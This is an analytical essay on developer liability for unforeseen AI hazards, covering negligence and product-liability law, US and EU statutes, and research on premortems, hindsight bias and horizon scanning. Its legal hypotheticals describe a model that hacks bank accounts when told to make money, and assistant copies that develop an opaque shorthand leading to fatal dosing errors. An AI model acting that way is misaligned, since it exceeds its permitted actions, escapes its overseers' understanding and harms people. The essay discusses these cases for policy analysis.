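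Most of the analysis so far concerns hypothetical cases. In one from van der Merwe and colleagues, a company releases a model, and months later a user tells it to make money. The model hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. They think the developer could plausibly be liable for failing to take reasonable precautions against a dangerous malfunction. They add that the hacking was "at least arguably" foreseeable, even though the developer did not foresee it. A developer in this position can't defend itself just by proving that nobody thought of the risk.

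In California, C also cannot blame the model. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that a state law, AB 316, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. C therefore could not argue that the assistants invented the shorthand by themselves, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

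Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main rule for foundation models, partly because it takes account of the benefits risky activities bring to others. But he wants courts to make it easier for victims to sue by letting them put a case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if a model clearly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance or does something closely analogous to a crime. A drug order with no units might well qualify. C would then want to show the jury everything it had done to look for hazards, while A would have no such evidence to offer.

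The records of a search can also hurt the developer, which weakens that incentive to search. Van der Merwe and colleagues observe that when AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, they support the conclusion that the misuse was foreseeable. The same could happen with a premortem. If somebody at C had written "copies might misunderstand each other" on a list of 300 worries, and C had set it aside as unlikely, the families' lawyers would show the jury that line and probably leave out the other 299.

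Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage leading developers from investigating and disclosing novel risks. He finds this especially disturbing because society relies heavily on those developers to discover such risks. He proposes regulation before release, in which public bodies or credibly neutral experts make sure developers investigate properly.

Strict liability would avoid some of this argument, because the developer pays for the harm even if it took all due care. C would then pay as much as A for the same deaths. American courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but that courts are reluctant to add to the list.

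### What anyone could have known

European product liability is also strict, but it has an exception for undiscoverable defects. Under the 1985 directive, a producer is liable for injuries that its defective product causes, even if the producer was not careless. The development-risks defence in Article 7(e) removes that liability if the producer proves that the defect could not have been discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge that existed when it put the product into circulation.

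The defence was controversial from the start. Thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects around 1960, was one of the main reasons people wanted strict liability. The Pearson Commission, which reviewed British injury law in 1978, objected that a development-risks defence could leave the victims of another thalidomide without compensation. The directive let each country decide whether to allow the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg excluded it altogether.

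Even an excellent search may not satisfy the defence. The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court because the British statute referred to what a producer of similar products might be expected to have discovered, which sounded like a negligence test. In its 1997 judgment, the European Court of Justice found no proof that British courts would misapply the directive, but it said the defence depends on the objective state of knowledge, including the most advanced level, and not on usual industry practice or what the producer itself knew. The only limit is that the knowledge must have been accessible. Advocate General Tesauro, an adviser to the court, gave the example of a study that a researcher in Manchuria publishes in Chinese in a local journal, which a European producer could hardly be expected to find.

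This test would have excused a chlorofluorocarbon producer in 1930 but probably not in 1975, after Molina and Rowland had published their paper. It would make no difference whether the 1975 producer had an excellent horizon-scanning team that missed the paper or no team at all.

The three email developers would be in the same position. If the defect was undiscoverable, the defence protects A, who never looked, as much as it protects C. If an accessible paper had described AI systems drifting into private shorthand, or if an ordinary test with two copies would have exposed the problem, the defence probably fails for both. Searching helps a company only by making it more likely to find the defect in time.

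Courts have disagreed about dangers that are known in general but can't be detected in the individual case. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before there was a screening test. The producers knew that some blood was infected but could not tell which bags. The judge held that the defence covers only unknown risks, so the producers could not rely on it. A Dutch court had accepted the defence two years earlier for blood infected with HIV, because no test could have detected the virus so soon after the donor caught it.

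On the English approach, a sufficiently specific known risk defeats the defence even if nobody can find the particular fault. This matters to a developer that admits its models will probably fail in ways it can't predict. But any new product may fail in unforeseen ways, so a court that counted that general possibility as a known risk would abolish the defence.

Directive 2024/2853 replaces the old rules for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and keeps the defence with the same objective test. The important change is that the relevant knowledge now includes what becomes available while the manufacturer still controls the product, which it usually does as long as it can update the software. C therefore could not rely indefinitely on what was known at release. Judges deciding whether the product was defective must also consider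 the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. That would make the missing test, with several copies running together, central to the case.

### American statutes that reward the search

Some American states have tried to reward companies for taking precautions. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* presumes that a defendant used reasonable care unless the state proves otherwise. It also provides that a defendant "may not be found liable" if it discovers a violation through feedback from other people, state agency guidelines, or testing, "including adversarial testing or red-team testing".

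The Texas statute protects a company that discovers a violation through an internal review and also substantially complies with a risk-management framework, either the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, or a similar one. Morgan Lewis' *Texas Joins the Emerging Landscape of State Level AI Governance* (2025) lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbour of its own, but the clause requires the internal discovery as well. A company that follows the framework and discovers nothing doesn't obviously get protection from this clause.

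This makes the Texas defence a poor fit for C. The defence is for a company that finds its own violation, and C found nothing. It would not apply to the hospital deaths anyway, because the act's main bans on private developers cover intentional acts, such as building a system to encourage suicide. Families cannot sue under the act. Only the attorney general can enforce the bans, and must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem.

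Legislators also loosened the requirements of the defence before the act passed. An earlier text, preserved in AGORA's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)* (2025), required the company to discover *and cure* the violation. The final defence mentions only discovery, although a separate clause stops the attorney general from suing a company that cures the violation in time. One stated purpose of the earlier text was to protect people from "known, and unknown but reasonably foreseeable, risks", which the final act changed to "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". The change may have been meant only to tidy the phrase, but it removed the reference to unknown risks.

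The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) contained a stricter version of the same idea. To use its defence, a company had to prove that it had found a violation through user feedback, red-teaming or internal review, cured it, and otherwise complied with a recognised risk framework. The defence worked only against the attorney general and did not block an injured person's claim under another law.

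Colorado has since repealed the defence. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original act's postponed start date. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), it removes the defences, the duty of reasonable care and the requirement to run a risk-management programme. Until 2030, companies will have 60 days to cure a violation before they face civil penalties.

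Developers' remaining duty is mostly to pass on information. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires them to tell their business customers about "known limitations" and "known risks" of automated decision systems. These disclosure duties don't require a developer to look for risks, and one that never looked has less to disclose.

California came close to giving developers much greater legal protection. Early drafts of Senate Bill 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models as acceptably safe. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield", because certified developers would have had a defence against certain civil claims. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces a later draft in which certification would have created a presumption that the developer had exercised reasonable care, which injured people would have had to rebut.

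The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 does not include the shield. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Developers do not have to hire an auditor, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make them liable. The state has until 2028 to write the criteria for approving auditors.

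That is roughly how *T.J. Hooper* treats custom. C could show the jury a good audit, and the families could reply that it examined the wrong thing. They might be right, since the statute defines an audit as an assessment of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit could confirm that C followed its testing policy without anyone asking whether the policy should have included two copies.

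### A European duty to look beyond the list

The European Union has gone furthest towards requiring developers to search for risks. Its AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are large-scale risks to such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that explains how companies can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

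The code names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also use a structured process to identify other systemic risks that their model could create. They list possible risks, drawing on broad categories of harm, experience with similar models, and reports of incidents and near misses. They then analyse the nature and sources of those risks and decide which ones are systemic.

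The code also covers some practices of organised foresight. For their assessments, signatories gather information that does not depend on testing the model, for example through literature reviews, forecasts, expert panels or public consultations. They write scenarios for each systemic risk. Their model testing must include open-ended tests that look for unexpected behaviours and emergent properties.

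However, the code requires this testing as part of evaluating a systemic risk that the company has already identified. Testers exploring how a model might assist a cyberattack could happen to find a different risk, but the company could also restrict them to the one it identified. The hospitals' dosing problem might never count as systemic. The code may not cover C at all if C built its assistant on another company's model.

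Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are binding, and a company that refuses to sign must show that it complies in some other way. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce those duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can also fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

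The Commission can fine a provider for an intentional or negligent infringement even if no accident has occurred. A provider that behaved like A could therefore be in breach before anyone was hurt, and could not defend itself by arguing that a search would have found nothing, though that argument might succeed in negligence law. A provider that had searched like C would be hard to fine for missing a hazard unless the Commission could show that the search was inadequate. To show that, its officials will need some idea of what an adequate open-ended search looks like, which the code largely leaves to the state of the art.

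### Searching on paper

A legal duty to take steps gives companies a reason to produce evidence of those steps. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, have dealt with a version of this problem for 30 years. In 1996 a judge there reviewed a settlement over Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to make sure the company has a system for bringing them important information, and that they breach this duty only if they do something like completely fail to try. The Delaware Supreme Court later added that directors are liable if they have such a system but consciously ignore it.

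For a long time shareholders almost never won these cases. Then, in 2015, ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination in the preceding years, but the board had no food safety committee and no procedure requiring managers to pass such reports on. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations, given its staff manuals and undergone inspections. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court allowed the shareholders' case to proceed, because none of this meant that the board itself was monitoring food safety, the most important risk for a company that makes only ice cream.

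The judges in *Marchand* looked past the manuals, which is encouraging for anyone worried about empty procedures. The case also bears on the engineer at C whose report nobody read, because if the board had never set up a way for serious safety reports to reach it, it would have failed in its duty whatever the outside red team had done. But the standard is low. In a 2009 case about Citigroup's mortgage losses, a Delaware judge held that directors are not personally liable for failing to predict the future. B's directors could satisfy the rule by receiving a regular report on the published list of hazards. Directors also owe this duty to the company, so any money usually goes to the company and not to the people it injured.

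Other evidence suggests that courts are often less sceptical than the judges in *Marchand*. *When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) analysed 1,024 US federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over time, judges became more willing to treat the presence of grievance procedures and anti-discrimination policies as evidence that an employer had complied with the law, often without examining whether they worked. Judges assessing an AI company's red-teaming could easily do the same, since they have far less experience of what good red-teaming involves than of employment policies.

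In 1991, American sentencing guidelines began to promise lower fines to companies with effective compliance programmes. The law professor Kimberly Krawiec argued in a 2003 article that this gave companies a reason to buy programmes that looked effective, and that there was little evidence the programmes reduced misconduct. She called the result "cosmetic compliance". *Ethical Compliance Programs and Corporate Illegality* (McKendall, DeMarr and Jones-Rikkers, 2002) compared 108 large companies and found that those with more elaborate ethics programmes did not commit fewer violations of workplace safety law.

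That comparison doesn't prove that elaborate programmes are useless, because companies that already have problems may be the ones that adopt them. Workplace violations at least show up in inspectors' records, but a search for unlisted hazards can end with a report that nothing was found whether the search was excellent or worthless. Reviewers can score an AI developer's published safety framework, but even a good score doesn't show whether anyone was really trying to find hazards.

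Defenders of safe harbours reasonably reply that if searching creates evidence for the other side and earns no protection, as Ramakrishnan fears, some companies will search less, and a half-hearted search may still be better than none. Some evidence suggests that offering protection can work. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial plants that had promised to police themselves under a programme that cuts penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. Plants were more likely to keep the promise when regulators watched them closely, and also when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Plants with a poor record were much less likely to keep it.

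This supports rewarding companies that search, provided somebody also checks on them. It counts against the Texas approach, which protects a company that discovers a violation whether or not the company fixes it. It also suggests that California was sensible to drop the certification shield, because a certificate would have protected the developer most in cases where the certifier had missed something too.

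A narrower protection might address companies' fear that their written records will be used against them. American federal courts already refuse to treat repairs after an accident as proof of negligence, so that owners aren't discouraged from fixing a broken stair. Legislators could similarly stop lawyers from using a company's list of imagined hazards as proof that it should have foreseen one of them. The protection would need an exception for hazards that the company took seriously and then ignored, since the list may be the only evidence that victims' families have.

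## Experiments on premortems, harm lists and hindsight

Developer C ran premortems before it released its assistant, and its lawyers would want to count them as part of a reasonable search. That argument holds only if premortems make people think of hazards they would otherwise have missed. Psychologists have studied such exercises since the 1980s, mostly with students and short plans. They have usually measured how many reasons for failure people give or how confident they feel, because both are much easier to measure than whether a hazard is real.

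### Where the 30 per cent comes from

People who recommend premortems tend to cite the claim that imagining an event has already happened increases "the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007), the short magazine article that made the exercise popular, credits this result to the researchers Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Training material such as Alliance for Decision Education's *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* has since repeated the figure. A manager who reads it could easily conclude that premortems catch almost a third more of the things that go wrong.

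In *Back to the Future* (1989), Mitchell, Russo and Pennington asked people to give reasons for events, varying whether the event was in the past or the future and whether it was certain. People who treated an event as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons than people who considered that it might happen. However, Collins points out in *The premortem*, an overview of the research, that the researchers did not assess the quality of those reasons. The experiment therefore supports a more modest claim than Klein's, which added the word "correctly".

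Suppose C's staff would list 10 worries in an ordinary review and 13 in a premortem. The three extra worries might include orders with no units, or they might be three more ways for a server to crash. We can't tell from the 1989 experiment which is more likely. The experiment suggests that the leader should announce the failure as a fact, since the certainty seems to have mattered more than the imagined jump forward in time.

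One of Klein's own examples suggests that the extra reasons may come from knowledge team members have not yet shared. A team was preparing software for military planners, and a member who had said nothing during a long kickoff meeting said in the premortem that one of the algorithms would take hours to run on the laptops in the field. The developers already had a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. The team therefore identified the problem and a solution without anyone having to imagine a new hazard.

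### Less confidence in the plan

In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins compared the premortem with other ways of criticising a plan. They had 178 university students read a lockdown plan for an outbreak of H1N1 flu. One group did a premortem, and the other groups wrote a critique, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, or did no exercise. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence rose most in the premortem group.

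Lower confidence is an improvement only if people had been too confident. Planners often are, but the experiment did not test whether the flu plan would have worked. The later rise in confidence is a little worrying for C, because a team that has thought of 13 problems and solved them may feel that it has dealt with all the risks, even though it has dealt only with those it thought of.

Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who assessed a university's plan to make everyone change their email password after a possible security breach. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence than those who imagined the plan had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the premortem alone or in groups made no detectable difference, but an experiment that small could easily have missed a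 modest one.

Some of the premortem's effect might come simply from asking people to think about something bad, so researchers have compared it with a prompt that asks for the worst-case scenario. In one experiment, 72 people used one prompt or the other on their own group's plan for an engineering task, and the numbers of reasons and solutions did not differ significantly. In another experiment, 82 people worked on a complex, unfamiliar plan, and the premortem produced more reasons. The two prompts led people to different categories of problem in both experiments, so a developer might learn more by using both than by repeating either one.

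A small experiment with 52 army cadets found better results outside the laboratory. The cadets worked in teams on six field exercises under time pressure, using a premortem for half of the exercises and a standard military review for the other half. With the premortem, they committed fewer fouls and were less likely to get stuck on one approach, and they took no longer. This is one of the few experiments that measured how a plan turned out. But the cadets could see the rules of each exercise in advance, so fouls were not really unknown hazards.

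Premortems can also lead people to focus on causes they can't control. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021) describes three studies and a pilot with 2,345 participants, who predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or solved anagrams. Those who imagined failing became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined success. But they also tended to blame their imagined failure on uncontrollable causes, such as bad luck or the weather, and they were no more likely to do anything to improve their results.

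Predicting basketball games is very different from building AI systems, and none of the participants had to worry about hurting anyone else. Still, a company could easily do the same thing. If C's premortem had produced a list of hackers, careless hospital staff and unhelpful regulators, C would have learned very little from it about what its own tests were missing.

People may not change their plan even when they identify it as a possible cause of failure. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023) followed ten teams, with 68 members, through the early stages of a year-long project. The teams came up with an average of 17.8 different reasons why their game might fail and 16.7 remedies. Excessive complexity was one of the main reasons, yet surprisingly few teams scaled back their designs.

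### One test against a real failure

The most relevant experiment for C is *How to Catch a Black Swan* (2016), by Gallop, Willy and Bischoff, because it compared people's ideas with what went wrong in a real project. The participants were 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, randomly assigned to teams of four to six. Some teams learned to brainstorm and others to do a premortem. All the teams then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo, so that it could explode near its target instead of only on contact.

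The scenario came from a historical case whose planners had missed some potentially catastrophic risks. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each suggested risk for creativity and plausibility. They also noted which suggestions matched the risks the planners had missed. According to Collins, the premortem teams produced more risks that scored above 70 on both scales and identified more of the missed ones.

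That is evidence that a premortem can help experienced people find a hazard that earlier experts overlooked. But 101 people make only about 20 teams, and they all worked on the same case. The result also depends on what the panel accepted as a match. For example, "The fuse might not work in all conditions" could count as finding the hazard or as a generic remark about fuses.

The hazard may also have been familiar to the people in the experiment. The scenario closely resembles the case of the American Mark 14 torpedo, whose magnetic exploder failed repeatedly early in the Second World War. Some engineers may have recognised the story, and all of them had the benefit of decades of later experience with fuses and sensors. Similarly, a chemist today would do much better than Midgley at listing the dangers of Freon. A closer test of the duty to imagine would need a hazard that no participant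 could have heard of.

Reports from working teams are encouraging but harder to interpret. *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System*, by Bettin, Steelman and colleagues, describes two premortems that their own six-person team held while planning a scheme to lend tablets to people with little experience of computers. The premortems took about an hour and a half and produced 30 possible failures and 33 solutions. Fifteen of the solutions were new to all six members.

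Many of the failures were mundane, such as a flat battery, a lost charger or a broken connection. Others were less obvious, such as borrowers damaging a tablet and hiding it, or an unenthusiastic librarian putting people off. No second team used another method, so it's impossible to say how many of these an ordinary meeting would have found. Bettin and colleagues warn that a premortem is not guaranteed to find every failure and cannot replace more deliberate methods in high-hazard work.

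EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 premortems held over almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. Its reviewers were very positive about how well the technique brought out risks. However, they already used and liked the method, so their opinion is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

### Listing the harms of AI systems

*AHA!* (2023), by Buçinca and colleagues, describes a tool built to help AI practitioners think of harms. The tool combines the people a system might affect with the ways the system might misbehave. For each combination, it generates a short story about the misbehaviour and asks a person or a language model to complete it with an example of harm. In a test on five uses of AI, crowd workers and a language model together produced a more varied set of harms than either did alone.

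The researchers then interviewed nine professionals who work on responsible AI. They said the tool had shown them harms they probably would not have thought of otherwise. This measures only what was new to those nine people, by their own estimate. Some also noticed that the tool replaces the problem of thinking up harms with that of reviewing a very long list.

For C, the more serious limitation is that such a grid can only combine what people put into it. With 20 groups of people and ten kinds of misbehaviour, the tool would generate 200 stories. If none of the ten is "develops a shorthand with other copies", C's staff could read all 200 without coming across that hazard, unless somebody thought of it while completing a story about something else. The tool would still be very good at catching a harm to an overlooked group, such as patients who never use the assistant themselves.

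*Farsight* (2024), by Wang and colleagues, describes a tool for developers who are writing the instructions for an AI application. It displays news stories about related incidents and uses a language model to suggest possible uses, affected people and harms. The researchers tested it with 42 people who build prototypes of such applications. Afterwards, participants were better at identifying potential harms by themselves, and they found the tool more useful than existing resources. So the tool seems to teach people something, which is better than just giving them a list. But the researchers measured only the harms people could name and did not track whether any of them occurred.

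A newer tool relies explicitly on past experience. *RiskRAG* (2025), by Rao and colleagues, drafts risk reports for AI models from about 450,000 published model descriptions and 600 real incidents. In a first study, 50 developers preferred its reports to the standard ones. In a second, with 115 developers, designers and media professionals, the reports encouraged people to choose between models more carefully. The studies measured which reports people preferred and how carefully they chose. A tool built on past incidents would have helped B considerably, since B's list might have been incomplete or out of date, but it would have helped much less with a hazard that had never happened.

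Language models have improved a great deal since the first of these studies, and current models might well propose hazards that the older ones missed. They could also make developers' lists more alike. Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that when writers could get ideas from a language model, readers rated their short stories more highly, but the stories were more similar to each other. Listing hazards is a different task, so the result may not carry over. If it does, developers who all consult the same two or three models may overlook the same hazards, and each will be able to say that it searched as well as its competitors.

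Almost none of this research shows that a prompt or tool caught a real, unprecedented hazard, partly because researchers can't score answers against a hazard nobody has thought of. They could give people or models only the information that existed before a past accident and see which hazards they identify, much as the torpedo study tried to do. A language model would be convenient to test this way, as long as its training data ended before the accident.

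The experiments so far support only the weaker claim that people who do a premortem usually say more and trust the plan less. That is probably enough to make it careless for a developer to skip one when hospitals will depend on the product, since a premortem takes only an hour and a half. But having done one gives C only a weak defence. A jury that understood these experiments would accept the premortem as a sign that C was trying, but would still want to know what else C had done.

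### Judging foreseeability afterwards

A premortem works by having people treat a failure as certain, which makes it easier to think of reasons for it. After a real accident, judges, journalists and the developer's own staff know that the failure happened, so they too can explain it more easily, and this may convince them that it was easy to foresee.

Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 scholarly papers about this tendency. The best-known experiments, which are among the earliest, appear in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of his 1975 paper. Students read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated the probability of four possible outcomes without knowing which had happened. Four other groups read the same passage with an extra sentence that presented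 one of the outcomes as the true one. This sentence was false for three of the four groups.

The estimates for the war, from English-speaking students, were as follows:

| Outcome | Students who did not know the outcome | Students who believed it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

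Across six versions of the experiment, learning of an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. It roughly doubled the odds, and the effect was greater for outcomes that had seemed less likely. One might therefore expect the worst distortion in judgments about accidents that surprised everyone.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the passage said that the British officers had learned caution only after sharp defeats. Students who believed the British had won found this highly relevant, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won thought it mattered much less. Similarly, a tester's note about unusually short messages would probably look like a clear warning after the hospital deaths, but before them it would have been one of hundreds of notes and might have looked like good news about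 efficiency.

Some increase in the estimate is reasonable, as Fischhoff acknowledges, because an event can be evidence that it was likely all along. Suppose a reviewer thought that C's assistant was equally likely to have a safe design, with a 1 per cent chance of causing a death in its first year, or a dangerous one, with a 20 per cent chance. The overall chance of a death would be 10.5 per cent. After a death, the odds are 20 to 1 that the design was dangerous, so the reviewer can fairly raise the estimate to about 19 per cent. But C had to decide without that evidence, so the higher figure, though a better estimate of how dangerous the assistant was, is a bad guide to what C should have believed.

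Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995) applied the idea to a legal judgement. Participants considered whether a city should pay somebody to watch a drawbridge that might become blocked and cause a flood. One group had only the information available to the city beforehand. Another group had the same information but also learned that a flood had happened, and decided whether the city had been negligent. Under the instructions, the city was negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood exceeded 10 per cent.

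In the first group, 24 per cent thought a flood likely enough to justify the precaution, while in the second, 57 per cent found the city negligent for not taking it. Lord Justice Denning's warning about "1954 spectacles" was therefore justified, and the effect was large enough to change the outcome of many trials. The verdict depended heavily on information the city could not have had. This doesn't prove that the second group was wrong about the city, since most of the first group could have been too relaxed about floods.

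Even when the probability of harm is fixed and known, people judge a decision more harshly if it turns out badly, which is called outcome bias. Baron and Hershey (1988) had participants rate decisions such as a surgeon's choice to operate, telling them how likely the patient was to die. Participants rated the surgeon's thinking as worse if the patient died, although the odds were the same either way. Critics could therefore agree with C about how foreseeable the hazard was and still think less of C's decision because of the deaths. That reaction is hard to defend as a judgement about how carefully C searched, though some philosophers would defend it as a kind of moral luck.

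The verdict "they should have imagined it" is even further from what these experiments tested. Fischhoff's students had all four outcomes in front of them, and Kamin and Rachlinski's participants knew that the bridge might flood, so they only had to set aside some of their confidence. To judge C fairly, a critic must set aside the idea that two copies of an assistant might develop a shorthand, and people can't forget an idea on request. This probably makes hindsight bias worse.

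However, Ofir and Mazursky reported in 1997 that a sufficiently surprising outcome can reverse hindsight bias, so that people say nobody could have seen it coming. A developer would naturally encourage that reaction, but it is no more reliable than the usual one. The public might excuse C too quickly because the mechanism was strange, even though a simple test with two copies would have exposed the problem.

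### What reduces the bias

Telling people to ignore what they know about an outcome has very little effect. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the average effect of knowing it fell only from 10.8 to 9.2 points. When he asked another group to guess how students without that knowledge had answered, the effect was 8.7 points. Neither reduction was statistically significant. Kamin and Rachlinski explicitly instructed a third group of participants to avoid hindsight bias, and 56 per cent of them still found the city negligent.

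Making people think about other outcomes works somewhat better. Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked neuropsychologists to judge how likely several diagnoses had been in a case whose correct diagnosis they already knew. Those who first had to write down a reason for each diagnosis showed less hindsight bias. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found that asking for too many alternatives can backfire. People who had to list ten ways an event could have turned out differently struggled to think of them, and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

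Investigators could avoid much of the problem by asking people who do not know what happened. They might give 20 independent experts C's product description and test plan, leave out the deaths, and ask which further tests they would want. If 15 of them asked for several copies to run together, investigators could fairly say that C should have thought of that test. If none did, the accusation would look much weaker. The experts would guess that something had gone wrong, because people rarely commission such reviews without a reason, and the method is useless once an accident has been on the news. It would work best if developers collected the experts' answers before release.

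Written records from before the accident matter for a similar reason. In another study Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Weeks or months later, they tried to remember their estimates. They recalled giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower probabilities to events they believed had not. An engineer at C who testifies that he was always worried about the missing units may be sincere, but a dated note would be much better evidence, for or against him.

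## Track records of horizon scans, crisis exercises and hazard analyses

Horizon scanners publish dated lists of the issues they expect to matter, so years later anyone can compare a list with what happened. People have rarely done this, and those who have were often checking their own work.

Conservation scientists began their annual horizon scans after failing to foresee the environmental harm from biofuels. President George W. Bush announced a programme to introduce biofuels in his 2006 State of the Union address, and the European Union followed with similar policies. Conservationists had not discussed the harm, which became clear only much later. Sutherland and Ockendon (2019) write in *Conservation issues on the horizon* that their field was unprepared but might have seen the problem coming if anyone had been looking.

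### The scan of 2009

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, followed up the 15 issues identified in the first scan. They reviewed the research on each issue, tracked how often scientific papers and news reports had mentioned it, and scored how much its importance had changed. Five issues, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile devices to collect environmental data, had widespread effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect, and three had not emerged.

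So the scan was right on 11 of the 15 issues if moderate effects count, and on five if they don't. Sutherland and Ockendon, who organise the scans, are more generous, saying that almost all the issues have grown in importance. One exception they mention is a change in denitrifying bacteria, which turn nitrates back into gas.

The scan raised issues that were new to many of the people who needed to know about them. In a 2010 survey of 12 conservation organisations, about three-quarters of respondents had not heard of microplastics, and about half had not heard of synthetic meat. By 2018, awareness of all 15 issues had increased.

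A few specialists already knew about microplastics, however. In a 2004 paper in *Science*, the marine biologist Richard Thompson and his colleagues had described tiny plastic fragments in the sea. The scan usefully brought this knowledge to more people, but finding a hazard that no specialist had noticed would have needed a different kind of search.

Scanning is also cheap. Sutherland and Ockendon report an annual budget of £9,000 and say they often spend less. That figure presumably excludes most of the participants' time, but a company like A, which never looked for hazards, could hardly claim that it couldn't afford a scan.

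### What a list of hits leaves out

A score of 11 out of 15, or 73 per cent, indicates how often the scanners' picks were good, but not how many important issues they missed. If 20 important issues emerged in conservation over the decade, the scan would have identified 11 of them, or just over half. If 200 emerged, it would have identified only 5.5 per cent with the same score.

For a duty to imagine hazards, the issues a scan missed matter more than the ones it listed, and the ten-year review did not count them. To count them, people who hadn't seen the 2009 list could write down the developments that most surprised conservationists over the following decade, then check how many the 2009 list included. A list of surprises from the years before the scans began would have included biofuels.

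Tracking the issues that scanners reject would also help. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe how participants consulted an estimated 700 people, gathered 96 issues and narrowed them to 15. The panel normally drops an issue if more than 55 per cent of its members have already heard of it. If several of the rejected issues have become serious by 2036, the scan will have failed because its scoring removed hazards that someone had thought of. A developer could run the same check if it kept a record of the ideas it rejected.

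The 2026 scan looks back at only six issues from 2016, and two of them show how hard it is to judge whether a prediction succeeded. One is artificial superintelligence, which the paper's highlights describe as having "undergone a rapid development". The applications discussed under that heading are tasks such as identifying species and processing sound recordings. AI has advanced enormously since 2016, so the prediction succeeded if it was that AI would become important for conservation, but these applications aren't what most people mean by superintelligence.

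The other is unregulated fishing in the central Arctic Ocean, which the 2016 scan described as a threat because the sea ice was melting. Ten parties, including Russia, China and the United States, then agreed to ban such fishing for at least 16 years, and the agreement took effect in 2021. A simple count would treat this as a false alarm, but people may have heeded the warning. Sutherland and colleagues concede that nobody can determine whether a scan changed what happened to an issue. The same problem affects apparent successes, since publicity from the 2009 scan may have contributed to later interest in microplastics.

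A scan can also identify a hazard and miss the consequences that turn out to matter. South African conservationists listed the spread of animal diseases to humans in their 2020 scan, just before Covid-19. *A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* explains that they concentrated on how treating human, animal and environmental health together might encourage conservation. They did not anticipate that lockdowns would stop ecotourism, which pays for a lot of conservation. The country's tourism sector lost more than 40 per cent of its jobs. A reviewer could fairly score the scan as a hit for listing the disease risk or as a miss for overlooking the effect on tourism.

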